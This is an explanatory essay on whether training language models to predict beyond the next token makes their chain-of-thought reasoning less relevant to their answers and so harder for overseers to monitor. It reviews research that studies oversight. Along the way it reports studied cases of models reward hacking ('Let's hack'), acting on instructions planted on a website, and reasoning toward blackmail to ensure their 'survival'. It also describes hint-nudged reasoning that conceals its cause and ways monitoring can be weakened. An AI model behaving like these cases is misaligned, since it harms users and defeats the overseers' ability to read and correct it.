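# Whether Training Language Models to Predict Further Ahead Makes Their Written Reasoning Less Legible

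## What it means for an answer to depend on written reasoning

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers now train them to do this at length. The written steps are called the model's chain of thought (CoT), and the people who oversee the model can read them.

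How much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on how much of the answer comes from that text and how much comes from internal computation that the model doesn't write down. Training could shift that balance. The standard method, next-token prediction, trains a model to predict only the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. Other methods also reward the model for information about what comes later, and the worry is that such training will lead the model to settle more of its answer internally before it writes anything.

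A broader version of this worry became a public dispute in September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that OpenAI's model Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race toward models that can't be monitored, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). What "in its head" could mean for a program depends on how the program produces text.

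### How a language model produces text

A language model splits the string (17+25)×3 into about seven tokens, though the exact number varies by model. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every position, each layer first combines information from that position and earlier ones, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result. The vector a layer holds at one position is called a hidden state. The model uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

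A sampling step then picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the input to the next forward pass. Hidden states from earlier positions stay available, so a layer working on the fiftieth token can use what the layer beneath it held at the third, but it can't use anything from the layers above it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include both Greenblatt and Pachocki, explains what this means for the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, and it can get from a late layer to an early one only through a token that the model has written. This limits the serial depth a model can reach without writing, which is the length of the longest chain of computing steps in which each step needs the result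 of the one before.

The path from the model's top layer back to its bottom layer also carries little information. When the model writes "42", the next forward pass receives that one choice from the vocabulary and nothing else that the top layer held.

### Why overseers read the chain of thought

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer but does not grade the steps. Korbak and colleagues liken the chain of thought to the model's internal activations, because this training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that the reward would discourage in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Researchers have found models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, or wrote that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website.

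The position paper gives two reasons to expect such disclosures. On some tasks a model can't succeed without writing its steps down, and on others it tends to write them down even though it doesn't need to. The tendency is the weaker reason for trust, because training could remove it without removing the model's ability to do the task.

Overseers already rely on written reasoning. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), one leading model is typically used to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. This advantage may be shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,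 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that, in the institute's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make monitoring successful are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Two routes from question to answer

A model asked for (17+25)×3 may write "17 + 25 = 42, and 42 × 3 = 126" before it answers 126. It could have computed that answer in two different ways. On the written route, the model works out 42 and writes it down, and a later forward pass takes the written 42 and multiplies it by three. On the hidden route, the hidden states over the question already contain 126, or enough information to compute it, and the answer position retrieves this through attention, so the answer doesn't depend on the written 42. Both routes can produce exactly the same text, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which one the model used.

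We can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by editing that reasoning. If a model writes 42 as an intermediate result and then has to multiply it by 3, we can change the 42 to 43, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. The answer depended on the text if the model now gives 129 (43 × 3), whereas the model bypassed the text if it still gives 126 (42 × 3).

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a real case much like this one in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model had to find 24% of 30% in a multiple-choice question, and it correctly reasoned its way to 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and had the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was also a choice and was slightly closer to 6%.

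In symbols, let *x* be the question, *s* the reasoning and *y* the answer. As *CausalFlip* (2026) sets out, the model generates *s* and *y* as a single sequence, with each token conditioned on everything before it, so that

$$p(s, y \mid x) = p(s \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, s).$$

The second factor allows the reasoning to influence the answer but doesn't require it to. If $p(y \mid x, s)$ is the same whatever *s* contains, the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Causal dependence is how much this probability changes when someone alters *s* and keeps *x* fixed. The dependence is usually partial. For example, out of a hundred continuations from the false 43, seventy might end in 129 and thirty in 126.

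How much an answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with the question. When Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the answer changed less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science set with or without reasoning, but on the algebra it scored 28% without and 43% with. They suggest, plausibly, that a model relies on the text when it can't solve the problem without it. So it is no cause for alarm if a model keeps answering 126 on a small sum, and the hard questions are the more interesting cases.

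The hidden route can pass through the same positions as the written reasoning, which matters a good deal for the effect of training. Each token the model writes adds a position with its own full stack of hidden states, and these may carry out computation that the token doesn't show. While the model is writing "17 + 25 =", the layers above those tokens could already be computing 126. Changing the words and changing the hidden states above them are therefore separate experiments.

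Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran the experiment on hidden states. They took a run with reasoning, overwrote the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with ones from a run without reasoning, and recorded how far the log-probability of the answer fell. As a control they did the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere. Leaving aside some safeguards against tiny numbers, their score for each layer is

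$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}}{\Delta_{\text{CoT}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}},$$

with negative values set to zero, and they define bypass as one minus the score. A small model with specific training for reasoning, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, averaged 0.082 across its layers. Phi-4, nearly four times its size and without that training, averaged 0.0065. It would be wrong to conclude that Phi-4 ignores 99% of what it writes. As they warn, an early layer may read the reasoning and copy what matters to other positions, and the score at later layers then drops to zero even though the text did its job.

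Statisticians call this kind of analysis causal mediation. It divides an influence into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through an intermediate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies it to hints planted in a question, with the chain of thought as the intermediate. The balance between direct and indirect effects varied by hint. A hint that gave the answer away outright made the model more likely to justify it after the fact, while with a subtler hint the written reasoning played a larger part in the decision.

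### Legibility, causal dependence and monitorability

Discussions of "transparent" reasoning tend to merge three properties that can come apart.

Legibility is whether a reader can understand the reasoning text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 to 4, giving a 0 to text wholly in a different language from the prompt. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer, and foreign-language text can earn full marks for it. Their tests included DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that occasionally switched to Chinese whatever the user's language. If it did so on an English word problem and based its answer on the Chinese steps, a user who doesn't read Chinese couldn't follow the reasoning. The answer would still depend on the text, and a monitor that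 reads Chinese could still report what the model was doing. Such lapses in legibility were rare, with five models averaging between 97% and almost 100% on hard problems they solved correctly.

An answer can fail to depend on a piece of written reasoning even when that reasoning is readable and useful to an overseer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four models in a staged scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. Some of the reasoning contained lines like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers regenerated the reasoning until nothing with that meaning remained, and the distribution of outcomes barely changed. An overseer who read such a line would have been right to expect trouble, even though the line did little to cause it. Sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect, so the finding does not extend to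 the whole chain of thought.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell facts about a model's behaviour from what it writes and does. The same study includes a case where only monitorability fails. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and collected chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish from there. The more of the text they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The text was therefore legible and influenced the answer, but nobody reading it could have learned that the professor's remark was behind the choice. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as whether to go back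 and reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when a hint was present.

Monitoring may also fail because of the reader. In Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a jury of three OpenAI models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It graded 42% of the analyses correctly, while always guessing the most common grade would have scored 53%. Two humans with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. Monitorability therefore always depends on the monitor, and a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model being monitored.

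### Four tests

Researchers who want to know how far an answer depends on the text mostly use one of four procedures.

They can cut the reasoning short, for instance after "17 + 25 =", and demand an answer at once; if 126 comes out anyway, the model didn't need the rest. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns this into a score by comparing the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, $p_k$, with its probability after all *T* of them:

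$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities agree. A score of zero means that the answer depends on the question alone. A high score is harder to interpret because, as *CRoS* (2026) objects, a cut also removes information.

Researchers can edit the reasoning, as with the false 43, or resample it. To resample, they have the model regenerate the text from a chosen step many times, then compare its answers when the new text keeps the step's meaning with its answers when the new text doesn't.

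Researchers can prevent the model from writing any reasoning and make it answer immediately. The model's ability to solve problems this way is its no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) capability. This measures how much reasoning the model can do internally, which may be more than it does internally when it is free to write.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from a model's hidden states. For example, they could use one to check whether 126 is already present at the end of the question, before the model has written a word. Finding 126 there doesn't prove that the model goes on to use it.

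### The question as a claim about training

Take two models with the same architecture, size, data and computing budget. Train one by next-token prediction. Train the other with a lookahead objective, meaning any training loss that directly rewards information about tokens or states beyond the next one. Give both the same questions, let both write out their reasoning, and make the same cuts and edits to what they write. Let *D* be the share of answers that change as a result. The claim under examination is

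$$D_{\text{lookahead}} < D_{\text{next-token}}.$$

In the arithmetic example, the lookahead model would answer 126 more often, and 129 less often, after someone has planted the 43. We would also expect it to have higher no-CoT capability, and a probe to detect its answers earlier. Neither result would establish the claim, because a model that can answer without the text may still use it. The claim also doesn't predict garbled text, because a model can write flawless English without using its written reasoning to reach the answer.

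The two models must also be about equally capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls. A stronger model may therefore need its written steps less, whatever its training objective. For reinforcement learning on long outputs, the comparison is between the same model before and after that training, on questions it could already solve. In both cases, the claim is that the answer depends less on the text because of a change in what training rewards, not because of a general gain in ability.

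## How objectives that look past the next token work

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that set what each layer computes, so as to lower a score called the loss. For next-token prediction the loss is

$$L_1 = -\sum_t \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}),$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to position *t* and *P* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the model gives that token a probability of one quarter, the loss at that position is 2 bits (taking logarithms to base 2). If it gives the token a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

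During training, the model always continues from the real text, even where it would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and it makes many tokens easy to predict. Suppose the training text contains the line "17 + 25 = 42, and 42 × 3 = 126". The model has to add to predict the first 42, but it can copy the second. At the token 25, it only has to predict an equals sign, so the next-token loss at that position doesn't reward having already added the numbers, whereas a lookahead objective rewards this directly. Next-token training may still reward it indirectly, because the loss at later positions also adjusts, through attention, what the model computes at earlier ones, but researchers disagree about how much this matters.

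### Several heads on one trunk

The idea of predicting several tokens at once is older, but most current work builds on a version from Meta. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, divide the model into a trunk, which contains nearly all the layers, and *n* heads on top of it. Each head is one further layer. All the heads receive the same hidden state from the trunk, and head number *i* predicts the token *i* places ahead. The training loss adds up their errors:

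$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_{\le t}).$$

With *n* = 4, the heads at the token 25 have to predict "=", "42", the comma and "and". The second head can only do well if the trunk's hidden state at 25 already contains the sum or something close to it. The answer, 126, is nine tokens after 25, so no head has to predict it until the second 42, four tokens before the model would write it. Four-token training therefore directly rewards a model for having a result ready slightly early, but it directly rewards having the final answer ready before the reasoning starts only if the reasoning is a few tokens long.

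After training, developers can discard every head except the first, which predicts the next token. They can also keep the extra heads to generate text faster through self-speculative decoding. The extra heads draft the next few tokens, the model checks the whole draft in one forward pass, and it keeps the tokens that match its own next-token predictions. Gloeckle and colleagues measured a threefold speedup on code, with the model accepting an average of 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens. Because the next-token head decides which tokens to keep, the model writes the same text it would have written without the drafts.

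To keep the comparison fair, the models with extra heads have one fewer trunk layer for each head added. A 32-layer model with four heads therefore generates text using only 29 layers. This gives it slightly less serial depth than the ordinary model, so any advantage must come from what its layers learned.

Whether the extra heads help depends on the model's size and the task. In tests of models trained on code, at six sizes from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, the small models did worse with the extra heads and the large ones did better. The largest solved 12% more problems than its next-token counterpart on one programming test and 17% more on another. For 7-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary language, multiple-choice scores did not improve, and with four heads they fell slightly. The models also used a written chain of thought to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics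 problems. There, two-token training did better than next-token training after 200 billion tokens but worse after 500 billion, and four-token training was worse throughout. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that MTP helps a model learn step-by-step reasoning from little data, but hinders it once it has learned to reason this way.

### The two-token identity

Their paper offers an argument from information theory for why the extra heads change what a model learns. Let *X* be the next token and *Y* the one after it, both given the text so far. The entropy *H(X)* is the uncertainty about *X* in bits, *H(X|Y)* is what remains of it for someone who already knows *Y*, and the mutual information *I(X;Y)* is the difference between the two. The same difference results if we start from *Y*, so

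$$H(X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y), \qquad H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y).$$

A two-token model standing just before *X* has to predict both tokens from there. Adding the two lines gives the quantity it faces:

$$H(X) + H(Y) = H(X \mid Y) + 2\,I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

A next-token model also predicts both tokens, but it predicts *Y* one position later, with *X* in view. Over the two positions it faces

$$H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(X \mid Y) + I(X;Y) + H(Y \mid X).$$

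The only difference is one extra *I(X;Y)*. Two-token training counts the information that the tokens share twice, and next-token training counts it once.

In the simplest example, *X* is a fair coin flip and *Y* repeats it. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, they share 1 bit, and knowing one leaves no uncertainty about the other. The two-token total is 0 + 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 bits. The next-token total is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 bit, because *X* fully determines *Y*. If *X* and *Y* were independent fair flips, both totals would be 2 bits and the extra head would add no emphasis.

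However, no training can remove the uncertainty of a fair coin. Its entropy sets the minimum loss, and raising that minimum doesn't teach a model anything. The argument needs a case where the earlier text determines the bit but the model hasn't yet learned how, much as 17 + 25 determines 42. Suppose both bits are 1, and the model gives each value a probability of one half but has learned that the second bit repeats the first. Under next-token training, its loss is 1 bit on *X* and zero on *Y*, so learning to compute the bit would reduce the total loss by 1 bit. Under two-token training, it predicts both from the same position with a loss of 1 bit on each, so learning the same computation would reduce the loss from that position by 2 bits, twice as much.

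Gloeckle and colleagues prove a version of the identity that covers such cases. Write *p* for the distribution of the data and *q* for the model's. Cross-entropies, which are what the training loss measures, then take the place of the entropies, and a relative mutual information takes the place of *I*:

$$I_{p\|q}(X;Y) = D(p \,\|\, q_X \otimes q_Y) - D(p \,\|\, q).$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from one distribution with a code designed for another. The first term treats the model's predictions for *X* and *Y* as independent, and the second uses its joint prediction. In the example with the unlearned bit, the two terms are 2 bits and 1 bit, so their difference, the relative mutual information, is 1 bit, which again counts twice in the two-token loss. The paper concludes that the added term gives the model an incentive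 to "precompute features" useful for the next step.

### Extra weight on tokens that decide what follows

A second argument in the same paper is about which tokens the objective emphasizes. Most tokens follow fairly predictably from the ones before them, but some, which the paper calls choice points, determine what comes after. The choice of a proof method or a particular line of code may decide whether the rest is any good, while the choice between two synonyms usually matters little.

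Training a model to predict several tokens ahead gives more weight to choice points, the steps that determine what follows. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A, B, C might be easy to predict at every step except the one from 5 to A. Before that step, B and C are also hard to predict because they depend on A. A model with three heads predicts the next three tokens from each position. From 3 it predicts 4, 5 and A, of which one is hard. From 4 it predicts 5, A and B, of which two are hard, and from 5 it predicts A, B and C, which are all hard. The choice point therefore produces 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 hard predictions, while an inconsequential step appears in only three predictions, one for each head. In general, with *n* heads, a choice point contributes *n*(*n*+1)/2 terms to the loss and an inconsequential step contributes *n*, so the choice point has (*n*+1)/2 times the weight. With four heads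 it has 2.5 times the weight, whereas in next-token training both count once.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each token either decides everything that follows or decides nothing. Real text has few such tokens, and the paper labels the argument speculation. The paper also tested a related explanation, that MTP teaches a model to share computation between neighbouring positions. When small models had to output the result of a polynomial expression, tripling a model's size improved accuracy less than MTP did. The researchers then inserted five or ten meaningless "pause" tokens before the answer, which give a model more positions to compute in without writing any reasoning. If MTP had taught the models to share computation, its lead should have grown. It stayed about the same, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the hypothesis.

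### The sequential version in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made DeepSeek-R1, brought MTP to a very large model at the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a chain of *D* small modules in place of Meta's parallel heads. The first module takes the main model's hidden state at a position, combines it with the token that really comes next, passes the result through one transformer layer, and predicts the token after that. A second module would take the first one's output together with one more real token, and so on. The full loss is

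$$L = L_1 + \frac{\lambda}{D} \sum_{k=1}^{D} L^{(k)},$$

where $L^{(k)}$ is the error of module *k* and λ sets how much the extra predictions count. DeepSeek used a depth of *D* = 1, so the model looks only two tokens ahead. It set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and to 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

DeepSeek's module receives the real next token before it predicts the second one, and this order matters for the information argument. In the case of the two correlated bits, the module can copy the first bit, so the shared information no longer counts twice. The main model is still under a different kind of pressure to compute ahead, because the module has only one layer to predict a token that the main model will soon predict with all 61 of its layers. The module can only do that well if the hidden state it starts from already contains the results of much of the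 computation. In the arithmetic line, the module at 25 receives the "=" and has to produce 42 with a single layer, so it helps if the main model has already done the sum.

The report says that MTP "may enable the model to pre-plan its representations" but does not test this. To measure MTP's effect on performance, DeepSeek trained each of two smaller models with and without the module, on the same data, and removed the module before testing. For the larger model, prediction of ordinary text hardly changed (0.658 bits per byte without MTP and 0.657 with it). Its score rose from 44.5% to 53.7% on a programming test and from 72.3% to 74.0% on GSM8K, but fell from 67.5% to 66.6% on a broad test of knowledge.

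DeepSeek-V3 works normally without the module but can also use it to draft tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that in practice the model accepts 80% to 90% of the module's guesses at the second token, which makes text generation 1.8 times as fast.

### How common MTP has become

By the autumn of 2026, MTP was an ordinary part of training for models with published methods. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) names DeepSeek-V3 and V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it, and also cites reports on Qwen, LongCat, Ling, MiniMax and Xiaomi's MiMo models. The list includes nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't help determine whether lookahead training had anything to do with the behaviour of Astra that started the dispute in September.

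MTP's future is less certain. DeepSeek recently dropped MTP from V4.1-Flash and replaced it with a separate drafting model, trained after the main training. If speed is the main reason developers use MTP, others may do the same. That would matter here because MTP alters the model's hidden states during training, while a drafting model added afterward need not.

### What the extra heads teach the trunk

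Teoh's paper also examines what the MTP loss does to the trunk. Training works by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each number in the model should change to reduce the loss. Take a head that predicts a token *k* positions early. Let *p* be its predicted distribution, and let *x* be a vector with a 1 for the token that actually occurred and 0 for all others. Let *q* be the model's own next-token distribution for that same token, which it produces *k* positions later, when the intervening text is in view. The gradient at the head's hidden state then splits exactly into two parts:

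$$W^\top (p - x) = \underbrace{W^\top (p - q)}_{\text{self-distillation}} + \underbrace{W^\top (q - x)}_{\text{residual}},$$

where *W* is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for each token.

The first part pulls the early head's prediction toward the model's own later prediction. It is the gradient of the KL divergence between the two distributions, and machine-learning researchers call this kind of training self-distillation. The second part, the residual, depends on which token occurs. Suppose that a certain word appears two tokens ahead 70% of the time, that the model's later prediction correctly gives it 0.7, and that the early head gives it only 0.2. Self-distillation always pushes the head's 0.2 up by 0.5. The residual pushes it up by a further 0.3 if the word occurs and down by 0.7 if it doesn't. Over many examples the residual's pushes cancel (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7),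 so they contribute only noise. When the model's later prediction is wrong, the residual also contains a real correction, but that correction shrinks as models improve and the noise does not.

Teoh found that the residual makes up about 80% of the MTP gradient that reaches the trunk. The residual's signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistently it points the same way across batches of text, was about a quarter of the self-distillation part's. This gap grew from 4.1-fold in the smallest model to 4.6-fold in the largest. A small step in the direction of the self-distillation part reduced the next-token loss, while a step in the direction of the residual increased it.

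Soft-MTP, Teoh's proposed method, keeps the self-distillation part and removes the residual from the gradient that reaches the heads and the trunk. This requires changing one line of code. Teoh compared three ways of training at four model sizes, on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with three extra heads and a loss weight of 1. Teoh measured perplexity on text of the same kind, where lower is better.

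| Parameters | Next-token | Standard MTP | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |

Next-token training is best in every row, as expected, because it trains only for what the test measures. Standard MTP's disadvantage shrinks from about 5% to 3% as the models grow, and at the largest size Soft-MTP removes nearly half of what remains. The order partly reverses on other tests. At 1.2 billion parameters, Soft-MTP has a slightly lower perplexity than next-token training on Wikipedia text (17.49 against 17.50) and a higher average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks (57.3% against 56.8%). After further training on mathematics, it solved 49.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 48.6% for standard MTP and 47.7% for the next-token model.

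*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding that training small models to look ahead lowers their next-token accuracy. Its models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and those trained with any of three versions of token-level MTP predicted text worse than those trained only on the next token, even though they had seen 12% to 21% more text. DeepSeek's version did worst by a wide margin, but its results also varied widely between repeated runs, so I would attribute that to unstable training at this size rather than to the design. Teoh's loss weight of 1 is also much heavier than the 0.1 to 0.3 that DeepSeek used, and lowering the weight makes the drop in accuracy smaller.

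Given these results, a lookahead model will often be slightly worse at predicting text than a next-token model, so if it needed its written reasoning less, lower perplexity could not be the reason. Standard MTP also probably encourages early computation less than its loss suggests, because much of its gradient is noise. Soft-MTP would be a cleaner test because it rewards a model specifically for arriving earlier at predictions it would have reached anyway. Teoh measured only whether answers were correct, and did not cut or edit the reasoning that led to them.

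### Objectives with a longer reach

Adding heads to look further ahead takes a lot of compute, because each additional token needs its own prediction over the whole vocabulary. Researchers have tried other targets. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) mentions the order in which upcoming tokens appear and "concepts" that each cover several tokens. Three further approaches differ enough in what they reward to matter here.

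**Future summary prediction** replaces the many heads with one, which predicts a summary of the text to come. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) try two kinds of summary in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*. The simpler is a bag of words, which records whether each token in the vocabulary appears anywhere in a long window ahead. Rare and informative tokens can count for more than common ones. For the other kind, they first train a second language model that reads text backwards. Its hidden state after reading from the end back to position *t* + 2 serves as the summary, and the head at position *t* learns to reproduce that vector.

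The bag of words comes closest to rewarding what critics of lookahead training fear. If a training text contains a question followed by a worked solution, and the window is long enough, then the bag at the last token of the question includes the answer, 126. The model lowers its loss if it can predict, before the first step of the solution, that 126 will appear. A four-token horizon gives no such reward. The backward-reading model learns to predict the token just before the text it has read, so its summary tends to keep whatever in the future text is relevant to the next token and drop the rest.

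Mahajan and colleagues use a puzzle called the path-star graph to show why it matters how far ahead an objective looks. Several paths lead out from one starting point, and the model must write out the path to a given goal from a list of all the links. Only the first step requires looking ahead to see which path leads to the goal, because the model can look up each later node in the list. With teacher forcing, a next-token model learns this lookup rule and then has little signal left for learning the first step. On graphs with two paths of six or eight nodes, next-token training and MTP both failed to generalize to new graphs, while the bag-of-words objective reached perfect accuracy. MTP failed on the longer paths even with four extra heads.

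A summary of all the later text can include much that is irrelevant. In another puzzle, where the text consisted of unrelated groups of items, the bag of words stopped helping once there were more than six groups, because most of its contents then had nothing to do with the current group. The learned summary kept its advantage. Mahajan and colleagues used it to train models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and report gains of up to 5% over next-token training and MTP on mathematics and coding tests. It also seems to do little harm to next-token prediction. Czinczoll and colleagues found perplexity per byte almost unchanged, at 1.685 against 1.683.

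**Next-latent prediction**, or NextLat, aims at the model's own hidden states. It comes from earlier work at Microsoft Research by Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They train a small additional network alongside the model. It receives the top layer's hidden state at one position and the next token, and has to predict the hidden state at the next position:

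$$(h_t,\, x_{t+1}) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{h}_{t+1}.$$

One loss measures the distance between the predicted and real hidden states. Another compares the token probabilities that the two states would produce. The network can also take its own output and the following token as input, so that it predicts two or more steps ahead. The experiments used chains of one to eight steps.

The small network has no attention, so it can't access earlier text directly. Any earlier information that will matter later has to be in the one hidden state it receives. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model predicts the next token perfectly and the small network predicts the next hidden state perfectly, then each hidden state is a belief state, meaning it contains all the information in the text so far that is relevant to predicting the rest. This holds even if the small network is trained to predict only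 one step ahead, because each state must contain enough information to predict the next, which must contain enough to predict the one after it.

A belief state can contain the inputs to a calculation without the answer. A hidden state that stores 17, 25 and 3 without adding or multiplying them has all the information needed for 126, so it satisfies the theorem. In practice, the small network is limited, and it has to predict the hidden state at "=", where the model will have worked out 42, from the hidden state at 25. That is easier if the hidden state at 25 already contains the sum. So NextLat probably does encourage early computation, but because the small network is limited, not because the theorem requires it.

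Like the extra MTP heads, the small network is needed only during training, though a developer may keep it for drafting. Teoh and colleagues sped up generation by up to 3.3 times this way. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 10.52 with next-token training, 10.83 with NextLat and 10.90 with two-token MTP. Czinczoll and colleagues propose LightMTP, which has a similar target but withholds the intervening tokens, so its head must predict a middle layer's hidden states up to four or ten positions ahead from the current state alone. One version matched next-token training exactly.

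**Latent lookahead training**, described in Apple's *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), changes what the model does when it writes. At chosen positions, the model pauses before writing the next token. It feeds the hidden state from its top layer back in at the bottom as if it were a token, and repeats this until it has τ such states. Training compares each state with one of the next τ real tokens. The states can all attend to one another, so what the model works out about the third token ahead can change its prediction of the first.

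Noci and colleagues illustrate this with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can only be a 3, which forces the first to be 1. A model that must fill in the first cell immediately has no chance to work this out. On full 9×9 puzzles, their method solved 35.5%, against 12.5% for next-token training. Giving the model an equal number of pause tokens also yielded 12.5%, so extra positions alone did not help on these puzzles. The gain must come from feeding the states back, from training them on future tokens, or from both. The method reached 91.8% against 80.5% on a set of logic questions, but made little difference on mazes (21.5% against 18.5%).

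| Objective | What the model learns to predict | How far ahead | Extra computation when it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The next token | 1 token | None |
| MTP with parallel heads | Each of the next *n* tokens separately | Often 4 tokens | None, unless the heads draft |
| MTP in DeepSeek-V3 | The next token, then the second given the first | 2 tokens | None, unless the module drafts |
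| Future summary prediction | Which tokens will appear, or a vector that summarizes the later text | A long window or the rest of the text | None |
| NextLat | Its own next hidden state, given the next token | 1 to 8 steps | None, unless the small network drafts |
| Latent lookahead | The next τ tokens, from hidden states it feeds back to itself | τ tokens | τ hidden states at each chosen position |

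Latent lookahead, in the last row, is the only one of these methods that raises the serial depth a model can reach without writing, which matters for oversight. MTP, future summary prediction and NextLat can only change how a model uses the layers it has. Latent lookahead adds a second path from the top layer back to the bottom, besides the written token. This path carries a full vector and produces no text, so a model trained this way can do more steps without writing them down, whatever its loss function rewards. If such a model depended less on its written reasoning, the new path could be responsible, so the result would be weak evidence about the effect of the training objective alone.

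## Three answers to the question and where they part

A lookahead objective rewards a model for having information about later tokens early. It is less clear whether the model then relies less on the reasoning it writes. One possibility is that it does, because it determines the answer before it starts writing. Another is that it still needs the written reasoning to solve hard problems. A third is that models may be coming to rely less on their text for other reasons, with the objective having little effect.

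Researchers have debated what could make written reasoning less useful to overseers, but they have focused mostly on reinforcement learning and architecture and rarely discussed multi-token prediction. Each of the three answers therefore combines premises that named people have defended with reconstructions of the missing steps.

### The threats that researchers have named

The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues lists four threats to monitorability.

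1. The reasoning may drift away from readable language. Until recently, nearly all the pressure on a model's language came from text that people had written or rated. Reinforcement learning on final answers has no such link to human language, and in some earlier experiments it led models away from legible English.
2. Developers may train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive. It might then look better while reflecting less of how the model reaches its decisions. Korbak and colleagues allow that such training could also make the reasoning safer.
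3. Pressure may reach the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also make its reasoning more pleasing. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks may, over many training runs, end up favouring models whose cheating the monitor misses.
4. New architectures may let models reason at length in their hidden states, with no need to write anything down.

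The list does not include lookahead objectives. The first three threats are mainly about how rewards in training might change the wording or candour of the text. Even if the text drifts into a private code, it may still be essential to the answer. Only the fourth threat is about reasoning that no longer happens in the text, and it is caused by the model's architecture. The paper comes closest to lookahead training in a brief remark about auxiliary objectives. Its example is a penalty on the length of the reasoning, which might lead a model to skip important steps.

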